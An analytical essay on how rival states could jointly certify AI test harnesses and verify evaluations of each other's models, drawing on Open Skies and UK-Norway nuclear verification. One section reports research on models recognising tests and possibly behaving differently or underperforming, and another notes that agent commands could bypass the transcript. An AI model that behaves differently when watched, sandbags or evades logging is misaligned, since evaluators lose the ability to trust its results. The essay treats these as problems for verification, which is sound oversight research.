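Individual members have since offered answers to three of the five questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada argued for openness about methods but would withhold dangerous data and details of successful attacks. France advised evaluators to start with the decision a test is meant to inform, and Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Each paper is by a single institute and does not bind the others.

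Another unsolved problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Seah and colleagues found that several agents mentioned the simulation, and the guidance warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

### How far the cooperation goes

Members of the Network have played unequal roles in its joint tests. Adan and colleagues reviewed every member's record in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading them also ran the models. Singapore and the UK did so each time. There is no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and provided the grading instructions. The published reports may leave out some work, and some members may have preferred a smaller role. Still, several members were in a position similar to that of an Open Skies state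 that receives film from other states' flights but conducts none of its own.

The members' common methods now cover principles and record-keeping. The members have also completed common test runs, though one institute often operated the software for the rest. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that by late November 2024 the American and British institutes had gone further and jointly tested a model from Anthropic.

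Under mutual acceptance, one government would rely on another's result instead of running its own test. None of the exercises tried this, and the Network's 2025 summary cautioned against treating the results as a sign that a model was safe to release. Adan and colleagues found no further Network exercise up to October 2026. So even close partners with access to one another's code have not yet agreed on when to accept each other's scores.

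## How an AI test harness could be jointly certified

Annex D of the Open Skies Treaty let members agree on what a camera could do before it flew, even though they trusted one another less than the Network's institutes do. A similar procedure could work for a test harness. The steps here are illustrative, although software for several of them already exists.

In this illustration, a national evaluator, the host, presents its harness to visiting evaluators from other states, including rivals, who examine it before anyone uses it on a model whose results matter. Proving later that the host tested the right model is a separate problem.

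### What the host would declare

A state that chose an aircraft for Open Skies observation flights had to describe it in detail. Annex C, in the Government of Canada's text, covers the type and configuration of every sensor and the height at which each one reaches its permitted resolution. It even covers fuel consumption and the number of sleeping berths.

The host would declare every part of its harness, from the prompts to the scoring rules, and the ability the test is meant to measure. It would also state the scores it expects from several named reference models. Visitors could check these scores, just as they could check the declared height of a camera under the Open Skies Treaty.

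Published AI results rarely come with so much detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in just over half the cases.

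The two sides would also write down in advance what counts as a pass. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a similar practice, preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments, and even on draft reports, before they start work on a model. Between rivals, this would also make it harder for a delegation that dislikes the result to invent a new requirement afterwards.

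### Reading the code

The host of a test harness would send its code before an examination, whereas an Open Skies host sent descriptions of its sensors. This is easiest if the code is already public, as it is for Inspect, a free framework for testing language models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a test has three main parts. A dataset holds the tasks with their correct answers or grading guidance. Solvers control how the model works on each task, for instance which prompts it gets and whether it can criticise its own answer. Scorers grade the result. Singapore's Moonshot is a similar framework.

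Public software resembles the commercially available cameras that Open Skies required. Visitors can also copy a harness exactly and run it at home, which they could not do with an aircraft. But if a task is too dangerous to hand over, such as one about biological weapons, they would have to read it on the host's premises.

However, people can read code for years without noticing its faults. Inspect dates from 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists faults corrected in October 2026 alone. Two scorers gave full marks whenever the program's tidying turned the correct answer into an empty string. When a test sent requests to several Hugging Face models at once, the software could use the first request's model and settings for the others. Agents' commands could also bypass the transcript. A delegation with one week might miss all three faults, and if a host had planted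 one, it would look like an honest mistake.

The visitors would also look for code that treats one developer's models differently from another's. They could test for this by running the same reference model under several names.

Grading needs separate attention because official verdicts can be wrong. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 attempts at tasks from four well-known benchmarks of tool use. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5 per cent. Some agents had failed on a technicality after doing the job, and others had passed without finishing it. Vaghasiya and colleagues then built a benchmark in which a program first checks facts, such as whether a file exists, and an AI judge grades only matters like the quality of a message. The judge cannot overrule a failed check. This method agreed with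 the experts 95.5 per cent of the time. It would also suit rivals, because both sides can verify that a file exists without trusting anyone's model.

### Reference models

Visitors could measure the bars on a calibration target with a ruler, but a model's ability can't be measured that way, so a reference model's known value has to be established by some other method.

States could check a harness by testing it on a frozen open-weight model, since each state can run an identical copy on its own computers. If several institutes test the model many times, they will learn what score to expect. A later harness that gives a very different score must differ in some way from the earlier ones. But this only shows whether harnesses agree, and if every institute used weak prompts, they would all agree on a score that was too low.

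The parties could test whether a harness detects an ability by training that ability into a model themselves. Suppose they invent a language of 500 words and teach five copies of an open-weight model 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 of the words respectively. If the copies learn everything they are taught and the harness brings out all they have learned, they should score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent on a vocabulary test. If they learn everything but score 0, 12, 24, 36 and 48 per cent, the harness is bringing out only three-fifths of what they learned. The series works rather like the bars of decreasing width on the German target. An invented language is harmless, and no model can have learned it before.

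Real training is messier, so the parties would have to check separately what each copy had learned. They would also need to test for harder skills, such as using an invented tool in several steps, because almost any harness can test vocabulary.

A more basic weakness of the method is that even if a harness brings out a model's knowledge of an invented language, it may still be bad at bringing out the model's ability to hack. Cameras don't have this problem, because one that separates two painted bars will also separate two similar objects on an airfield. Teaching the reference model some real hacking could address the weakness, but few governments would want to help a rival build such a model.

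*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses similar controls, adapted from a method Kaplan used to study whether more efficient ways of running models affect the quality of their answers. Kaplan set in advance how small a difference had to be to count as none. Kaplan then tested the method on two samples from the same unchanged model, to see whether it would report a difference that did not exist, and on cases with a known difference. A harness should undergo both kinds of trial, since one that always reports a high score would pass any test made up only of capable models.

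### Repeatability and reproducibility

In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement with the same equipment, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories make the same measurement.

Even the repeatability of AI tests can be poor. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one benchmark 23 times without changing the model or the set-up, and the score ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent. The benchmark relies on an AI judge, and such judges are not fully consistent. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2 per cent of repeated items although its temperature was set to zero, which should remove most of the randomness. According to the Network's guidance, some variation remains at this setting, for example because of how a provider groups requests.

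*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller 2024) advises against setting the tested model's temperature to zero to get steadier scores, because this changes what the test measures. In its example, a model takes a true-or-false test on which its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from one-third to certainty, so its average score is 67 per cent. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question right on which its chance was above one-half, and its score rises to 75 per cent.

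### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two institutes test the same reference model on the same 500 tasks, with one attempt per task. One reports a score of 62 per cent and the other 55 per cent.

The standard error of a score is the typical size of the error due to chance. For a pass rate p on n tasks, it is the square root of p × (1 − p) ÷ n, which is about 2.2 percentage points for each institute. If the two scores came from independent samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of 2.2² + 2.2², or about 3.1 points. The 7-point gap would then be about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40.

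The institutes would have good reason to suspect a real difference, but they would not know its size. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from 1 to 13 points. To reduce the margin to 3 points at pass rates near 50 per cent, each institute would need about 2,100 tasks:

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 2,100

With 40 tasks, the size of the Cybench benchmark, the margin would be about 22 points.

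This calculation does not account for both institutes using the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for the model on any harness and lower both scores. Pairing the results by task removes much of this shared variation.

| | Second institute: passed | Second institute: failed |
|---|---|---|
| First institute: passed | 240 | 70 |
| First institute: failed | 35 | 155 |

The model had the same result at both institutes on 395 tasks, so these tasks do not show which harness is easier to pass. Of the other 105, it passed 70 only at the first institute and 35 only at the second. If the harnesses were equivalent, each of these 105 passes would be equally likely to come from either institute, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

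The standard error of the paired gap is the square root of (105 ÷ 500 − 0.07²) ÷ 500, or about 2 points. The same 7-point gap is now about 3.5 standard errors, and its plausible range narrows to between 3 and 11 points. If the two harnesses still disagreed on about a fifth of the tasks, a margin of 3 points would require 900 tasks instead of 2,100.

Rivals can do this only if they exchange the result of every task. If they exchange only averages, they lose the extra precision and the list of 105 tasks on which to look for the cause. Reading both transcripts of each of those tasks would be manageable. Vaghasiya and colleagues' reviewers spent 89 hours on 496 tasks, and at that speed 210 transcripts would take about 38 hours. Their software, Harness Lab, can line up two runs by task and find the first turn at which they diverge.

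### Repeated runs and the size of an acceptable gap

Each institute could also run the whole test several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does, so the repeat runs are usually worth the money.

Repeating each question can only partly reduce the uncertainty about how a model would do on similar questions in general. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four attempts at each question halve the variance of the score. No number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from which questions the evaluator happened to choose. NIST's *New Report* calls the score on a particular set of questions benchmark accuracy, and the score across all similar questions generalised accuracy. The parties mainly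 need benchmark accuracy to compare two harnesses, and because they have already fixed the tasks, more runs can keep reducing the uncertainty.

Suppose each institute runs the 500 tasks four times, the averages are still 62 and 55 per cent, and the runs within each institute have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the gap is then 1.4 points, so the 7-point gap is about five standard errors.

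The formula in *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data that draws on an international standard, shows how much of the variation comes from the laboratories:

reproducibility variance = variance of the laboratory averages + (1 − 1/n) × repeatability variance

Here n is the number of runs at each laboratory. The variance of 62 and 55 is 24.5, and three-quarters of the repeatability variance of 4 is 3. Their sum is 27.5, and its square root is about 5.2 points. Results therefore vary by about 2 points within an institute and about 5 between institutes, so the institutes should look for a difference in their equipment. An estimate from two laboratories is very rough, which is a practical reason to invite more than one group of visitors.

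All these calculations assume that tasks are independent. If 500 hacking tasks use only 50 different servers, a fault in one server affects ten tasks on average. Miller found that, for a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

The parties would still have to decide how large a gap they can accept. A rule that rejects a harness only when the gap is statistically significant would be easy to abuse. With 50 tasks instead of 500, a gap of 7 points would be less than one standard error, so a host with a bad harness would ask for a short trial. A better rule would make the host show that the harnesses agree. Suppose the parties set a limit of 5 points in either direction and require the whole plausible range for the gap to lie within it. A gap of 1 point with a margin of error of 3 passes. The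 paired result above, between 3 and 11 points, fails, and a short trial nearly always fails because its margin of error is too wide.

### The signed report and its fingerprint

When a harness fails, the two sides would read the transcripts, correct the cause and run the trial again, much as the institutes did in the 2024 pilot. Every correction creates a new version, so the two sides would have to identify which version they are approving.

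They can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly produce another file with the same string. The signed report would contain the hash, and anyone with a copy of the harness could recompute it.

The hash has to cover everything that can affect a score. Inspect already displays the revision of the test's code alongside details of its dataset and scorer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer*. But a code revision does not normally cover outside software the test depends on, or the AI model that grades the answers. If the grader runs on a company's servers, the company can change it without telling anyone, and the evaluators have no file to hash. A certified harness would therefore need a frozen open-weight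 grader, even if a company offered a better one.

The parties would also sign the logs of the trial runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* describes how Inspect can record who changed a score, when and why. It can also mark results as invalid and record settings that someone changed during a run. These features are useful among colleagues, but the author's name is only a line of text, and a dishonest evaluator could type any name or alter the file with other software. If both sides signed a hash of each log as soon as the run ended, they could detect later changes, just as the seal on an Open Skies film container was meant to reveal tampering.

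As in Annex D, each participant could refuse to sign. Criteria agreed in advance would not prevent an unexplained refusal like the American one over the Tu-214ON, but other governments could check the logs to see whether the harness had met the criteria. The parties could also require an objector to name the criterion the harness failed.

A signature would confirm that the harness behaved as declared on the reference models, but would not guarantee that the test predicts real-world danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain hard to verify even if states solve the security and model identity problems, because the science of evaluation is at an early stage. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* makes a similar point and calls for qualified examiners,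 whom a certification system would also need.

### Changes and doubts after certification

Inspect had 11 releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. Under Annex D, certification takes at least 67 days from notice to the end of the examination. At October's pace, Inspect would have more than two dozen releases in that time. A host can skip some of them, but not all, because some correct scoring errors or security problems.

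The parties would therefore need a faster procedure for small changes. Rerunning reference models is much easier than flying an aircraft over a target again, and a computer can do it overnight. The rules might look like this:

| What happens | What the parties do |
|---|---|
| The host changes only how results appear on screen | It notifies the others and publishes the new hash |
| The host adds a connection to a new developer's models | Both sides rerun the reference models |
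| The host corrects a task, prompt, setting or scoring rule | Both sides rerun the reference models and read the transcripts of tasks whose results changed |
| The host adds a new kind of task or a new grader | The harness needs a new certification |
| A member suspects that the harness no longer matches the certified version | The host shows the hash and repeats a trial run in front of the member's experts |

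The last rule follows the treaty's procedure for challenging a sensor.

Version numbers don't reliably show which rule applies. Many developers use three-part version numbers, in which a change to the third part is supposed to mean a small correction. All 11 Inspect releases in October changed only the third part, yet four list "breaking changes", which can stop existing tests from working as before. Another release changed the order in which some prompts present text and images, with a warning that scores may shift. The visitors should therefore judge a change by its effect on the reference models, whatever the host calls it.

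### A minimum strength instead of a maximum

The Open Skies Treaty capped camera resolution. A harness that tests for dangerous abilities would instead need a minimum strength, because the main worry is that the test will be too weak.

The treaty's closest precedent is the taxi option, under which the host state supplied the aircraft and had to equip it with sensors of the maximum permitted capability. This requirement worked because the treaty defined that maximum, but there is no obvious equivalent for elicitation, the process of drawing out what a model can do.

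A limit on the computing budget is difficult to choose. In the joint exercise of 2025, 2.5 million tokens would have looked adequate, because a larger budget hardly helped. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports later tests in which newer models gained much more from a larger budget. About 8 per cent of the hacking tasks in its suite were solved only with at least 10 million tokens. The institute also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models succeed 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length rises to 14 hours.

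The institute's answer is to test models at several budgets and report how the score changes. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Certification rules could require the same tests and disallow any claim that a model is safe if its score had not levelled off. This would be expensive, which would give a state that wanted to hide its model's abilities a legitimate reason to object.

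States would also have reasons to want an upper limit. A strong harness produces transcripts of successful attacks and reveals to a rival how capable the model is. Limiting the elicitation would defeat the purpose of the test, but the parties could limit the subjects instead. Just as Article IV lists the permitted kinds of sensor, a certificate might cover hacking and biological weapons but forbid the host to add tasks on other subjects, such as military planning.

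### How quickly a harness would age

The 30-centimetre limit was still in force when the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) described the move to digital cameras. Companies were by then selling satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, which made the limit less impressive. But its meaning hadn't changed, and inspectors could test digital cameras with the same kind of painted bars they used for film.

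A harness loses its value faster. When most models solve nearly every task, their scores no longer show which model is stronger. The Network's guidance calls such tests saturated and advises evaluators of frontier models to watch for them. Adding harder tasks fixes this but creates a new harness.

A harness may also fail to work with new models. Inspect's October releases added support for models from several developers, and one release fixed an error that made unfamiliar Claude models fail when an agent's tools changed. If a host had frozen the harness before that fix, a new Claude model could have scored low because of the error. An inspector who did not read the transcripts might have taken the low score as a sign that the model was harmless.

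The reference models also become outdated. A frozen model remains useful for checking whether the harness has changed, but over time it becomes less like the models that governments worry about. Going by the budget results, an old reference model might reach its best score with 2.5 million tokens, and the harness would pass calibration, even though a new model would need 20 times as many to reach its own best score. The parties would have to add a recent open-weight model regularly and keep the old ones for comparison, though the strongest open-weight model is usually weaker than the best private ones.

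Certification would probably have to expire after some months. Each renewal would give a reluctant state a chance to refuse, as Open Skies members found when they distributed flights each year.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an airfield being photographed, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding work, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like 89 per cent of the time and the weakest 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three families of private models, the newest did best.

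A model that can say whether it is being tested when asked may not consider the question during a test. But some models raise it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, internal activity could be used to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use.

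It is much less clear how often this changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises research that found only a limited effect on behaviour when models said they were being tested. In another study it cites, only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between the two settings. But Li and colleagues point to several experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test changed models' behaviour on safety tests. Recognition can therefore affect results, but nobody can assume that it has done so in a particular test.

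The direction of the error is also uncertain. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. Evaluators therefore cannot correct the error by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

In a joint certification, the two sides could at least measure how recognisable the harness is. Li and colleagues' software works with any test that runs in Inspect, so both sides could apply it to the same tasks and set a limit. They would first need to agree on which ordinary transcripts to use for comparison, because Li and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of the variation in models' suspicion of such transcripts depended on which model had written them, enough to change the ranking of the models. A delegation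 that wanted to reject a harness could probably find transcripts that made it look artificial.

Evaluators have also suggested making tests more like real work, and the Network's guidance tells them to report any sign that a model recognised the test. Another suggestion is to study or alter the model's internal signals, but this requires access to its weights, which a rival state would be very reluctant to give.

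An evaluator may sometimes have to withhold a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The rules for a certified harness should allow this outcome and set the conditions for it in advance. Otherwise a government could accept favourable results and dismiss unfavourable ones by claiming that the model had detected the test.

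## Running an agreed test on a rival's model

Once rivals have certified a harness, they still have to run it on a model that one of them wants to protect. This section calls the state whose model is being tested the host, and the rival's evaluator the visitor. No rival states are known to have run such a test, so the arrangements and the worked example are hypothetical, although most of the tools exist.

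The host mainly fears theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a drive the size of a phone. The visitor fears that the host will present a weaker model or falsify the results. It also wants to keep its test tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to do badly on those tasks alone, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out.

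### Where to run the test

An observing Party that brought its own aircraft to an Open Skies flight took home only photographs, but an evaluator that ran the test on its own computers would need the model's weights. The host would have to trust its rival to delete them afterwards. This arrangement works for open-weight models, and CAISI tested DeepSeek this way, but hardly any government would accept it for its best private model.

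The host can keep its model's weights at home if the test runs on its own computers while the visitors watch. As under the Open Skies taxi option, in which the host supplies the aircraft, the host has a reason to provide bad equipment, since it may want its model to look harmless. Open Skies visitors could check a camera by flying over painted bars. Running a reference model on the host's computers is a weaker check, because someone could program them to report accurate results for the reference model and false results for the model being tested.

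The two states could also build a facility that neither can enter alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes small clusters of this kind that let a lot of information in but very little out. NATO rejected a shared Open Skies fleet partly because of the cost, but testing a model takes far fewer machines than training one, so cost may be less of an obstacle here. A harder problem is that whoever makes the chips could tamper with them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique sufficient to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary.

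| Where the test runs | What the host must trust | What the visitor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor's computers | The visitor will not keep a copy of the weights | The host handed over the right weights |
| Host's computers, with visitors watching | The visitors and their software carry nothing out | The host's chips, software and logs are honest |
| Joint facility | Neither the building nor the machines leak | The host brought the right weights and the machines run them honestly |

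The host's computers are the most likely starting point because they already exist. A joint facility would protect both sides better, but the two states would have to agree on a site, guards and suppliers before the first test.

### An instrument that two countries built together

Inspectors who verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads have a similar conflict with their hosts. The host must be sure that the measuring equipment reveals nothing about the warhead's design, and the inspectors must be able to trust its readings. According to PNNL, an American government laboratory, nuclear specialists use "certification" only for the host's check and call the inspectors' check "authentication". The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows only whether the object passed.

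The United Kingdom and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a version in which a detector recorded gamma rays from a sealed container, and a small computer compared them with the material the host had declared. A green light meant the material was there, and a red light meant it was missing or there was too little of it. The device then deleted the measurements.

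Nobody could tell from the device's coloured light whether its result was true, so both countries had to be satisfied with the design. Each country built a prototype from ordinary electronic parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any part, which let them check parts thoroughly for alterations.

Britain and Norway tried the information barrier in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. To avoid spreading nuclear secrets, they swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear-armed state and the British played inspectors from a non-nuclear state. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and its staff took every measurement under the inspectors' supervision. But the inspectors mixed their own glitter into the adhesive on the seals and photographed the random pattern, so the host could not replace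 a seal unnoticed. The inspectors used the barrier four times, got a green light each time, and reported high confidence that they had tracked the object throughout.

The inspectors in this exercise did not authenticate the host's equipment, which is one of the hardest steps. A later exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went less well. The countries reversed roles, and the British hosts put security first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the Norwegian inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the building and could not rule out that the host might fool the detector.

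In autumn 2012 the device measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The team also wrote its software twice, in a high-level and a low-level programming language, to learn which version was easier to check. In 2015 the two governments still called the device a research tool. They are allies, and they had spent eight years on a device that makes one kind of measurement. A test harness is far more complicated, so rivals should expect it to take a lot of work.

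*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a different way to share the work, one that would suit computers well. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, and the inspectors supply the program that runs on it. Each side also has its own unit for reading the result.

### Following one run

For software, the closest thing to an information barrier is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can run code privately and attest which code it ran. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how the attestation works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a report containing hashes, or fingerprints, of the software it has loaded. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature, so each participant can verify the report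 without relying on a rival's word.

Suppose a visitor wants to test whether the host's new model can hack. The visitor has secretly written 5,000 tasks of a kind the harness's certificate covers. A week before the test, the host hands over a hash of the model's weights and the visitor hands over a hash of its tasks. If the host then switches to a weaker model, or the visitor writes harder tasks, the hash will no longer match. Both sides also publish the hashes of the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a public log for this, so that nobody can later change what counted as the correct set-up.

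The two sides then choose the machine and the tasks at random. Each side secretly picks a long random number and gives the other a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers and add them together, and the sum determines which of the host's ten identical servers runs the test and which 500 tasks the model gets. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The sum also picks a second server for the visitor's engineers to take apart. If the host had doctored all ten servers, the engineers might find out, and if it had doctored only one, the test would probably run on another.

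When the chosen server starts, the visitor sends it a new random number, which the chip includes in its signed report so that the host can't reuse a report from an earlier, honest run. The visitor then compares the hashes in the report with the published ones. If they match, the two sides encrypt the weights and the tasks so that only the protected area can read them, and upload them.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) warns that the protected area does not by itself stop a program from sending data over a network or writing it to a disk. The two sides therefore have to read the code that handles the secrets, and could also disconnect the server from outside networks. The program could let the tasks use the model but not read its individual weights. Letting very little information leave the machine would further protect the host.

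During the run, the program adds each answer to a log together with a hash of the previous entry, so if anyone removes or changes an entry, the hashes no longer match. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes signed statements that tie an output to the exact weights, the inputs the parties committed to, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). Both sides sign the log at the end, and how much of it to release is a separate decision.

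Finally, the two sides draw some of the 500 tasks at random and check them again on a different machine. Cankaya and colleagues give a formula for the chance that such a check finds at least one false record:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the share of records that are false and k is the number checked. If the host had falsified 25 of the 500 results, enough to move the score by 5 percentage points, checking 60 tasks would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. If it had falsified only five, the chance would be about 45 per cent, but the score would have moved by just one point. A random check is therefore good at catching large-scale falsification, but less suitable when a few successes matter a great deal, for instance on the hardest hacking tasks. The two sides should recheck all of those tasks.

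Honest repeats of a test can also give different answers, because small rounding differences between machines can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (2025) covers how to verify a model's outputs despite this problem. One approach is to feed the recorded answer back into the model and calculate how likely the model was to choose each word. The two sides would still have to agree on how unlikely an answer must be before it counts as false, and a careful cheat could stay just within that limit.

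### What people in the room can add

An observer can see whether the server on the rack is the one selected in the random draw, whether an extra cable leaves the room and whether someone has broken a seal overnight. Software on the server cannot reliably check these things. The observer cannot see one model replace another in a computer's memory.

Inspectors can also change the test as they go. Scher and Thiergart note that a good evaluation may require evaluators to retrain the model slightly or examine its internal workings. A program for this is difficult to approve in advance, so they suggest that inspectors in a secure joint facility may be more practical.

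In the 2009 nuclear trial, inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, which gave some of them a chance to take measurements unsupervised. The two sides also became friendlier as the work went on. Norway and the United Kingdom say that conversations during an inspection can help with unforeseen problems, but warn that inspectors may mistake their trust in the hosts for confidence in the process. They use "confidence" to mean a judgement based on evidence and "trust" to mean a belief about the other side's intentions. Rivals need a process that gives them confidence even when they have very little trust.

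### Whether the hardware is secure enough

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the methods for secure testing were "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations", but they were much less sure about the hardware. Nvidia had not designed the protection on its AI chips to withstand advanced physical attacks, and this protection worked on only one chip at a time and needed more real-world testing. They estimated that it would take one to four years to develop a reliable way to prove that the deployed model was the one tested.

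*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) followed with a working prototype, which ran three benchmarks on a small Llama model inside a protected area of Amazon's cloud computers and published a signed statement linking the model, the test and the score. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip, and processed fewer than two tokens a second. At that speed, an agent that used 2.5 million tokens, the budget in the Network's 2025 exercise, would need almost 16 days for a single attempt. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected AI chips to be much cheaper, with an overhead of perhaps five times.

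They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed version, which also had less room for text, answered 51 per cent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, against 59 per cent for the uncompressed version. A host that wanted a low score could exploit such a limit.

Later sources show more progress in software than in chips. *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026) describes how to hide both the model and the test from the other side. But in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still called the restriction to one chip the central limitation. It took this from earlier work, and noted that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would lift the restriction. It also said that if a cryptographic method built into a chip becomes obsolete, the owner must replace the chip. MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart work, repeated in its 2026 *Summary*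 that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

Running the test on the host's own servers increases the risk of tampering, because the host has unlimited time alone with them. If it extracted a chip's signing key, it could forge the chip's reports. To counter physical attacks, *TEE Anchor* (2026) presents a tool that lets an organisation add its own endorsement of a machine to the manufacturer's and revoke it later. Two rivals might each have to endorse the machine, and keeping it in a jointly guarded room would limit the time either spends alone with it.

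Both sides must also trust the chip's maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so a Chinese evaluator has little reason to rely on their certificates. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from the hardware it trusts. If an American and a Chinese chip both ran the test, matching scores would be hard to dismiss. But the host's weights would then be on both chips, and a thief would need to break into only one of them to steal the weights.

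### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that either is the version that the public or the army uses. The nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. They could follow a container from room to room, but could not confirm that it had held the declared weapon at the start. Norway and the United Kingdom called this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it.

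For AI, the host could also run its public service on protected chips. Under Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the chip checks that the weights match the audited ones, does not start if they differ, and gives the user a signed statement with each answer. This would depend on the host's cooperation but not on its honesty. It would be a large commitment, because every server that runs the model would need protected chips, whereas the test needs only a few servers.

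Updates are another difficulty, because developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and even a harmless change produces a different hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-resistant record of changes, which could show that the released model is closely related to the tested one. The two sides would have to decide how much a model can change before it needs a new test.

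Visitors could also try to recognise the model from its public answers. This becomes hard if the host sends only some requests to a substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a statistical test comparing samples of answers did no better than chance when a fifth of the requests went to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect such partial substitution, but its auditor needs the declared model's weights. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also needs them, and its developers had not tried it against an opponent who knew how it worked.

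Visitors cannot have the weights of a rival's private model, but a joint facility could keep a sealed copy after the test. To check that the public service runs the same model, visitors could send it ordinary-looking requests, take the answers to the facility and compare them with the sealed copy's answers. This check would not work for a model that only the host's army or its own researchers use, because outsiders cannot send it requests.

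### Models that nobody declared

Even a perfect test of one model does not rule out a stronger one elsewhere. Bulganin objected to aerial inspection in 1955 because a large country could hide whatever it liked, and a model is much easier to hide than an army. The computers used to train a model are harder to hide than the model itself, so most proposals call for tracking chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies two things states would need to verify: that declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A state that wants to cheat will choose the easier route, so strict controls on declared sites achieve little if nobody looks for hidden ones.

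For the first part, Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits at the boundary of a data centre and hashes everything that goes in or out. The visitor receives only the hashes, and a passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, lets the host check that nothing else is leaving. The visitor can later pick a hash at random and require the host to show, in a secure facility, which computation produced the data. With 3,200 challenges, the visitor would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that misreported one record in a thousand. The design does not need a chip that both sides trust, but it assumes that someone physically monitors the site for other connections. It also does not directly prevent hidden work, though it makes the results hard to take out of the building.

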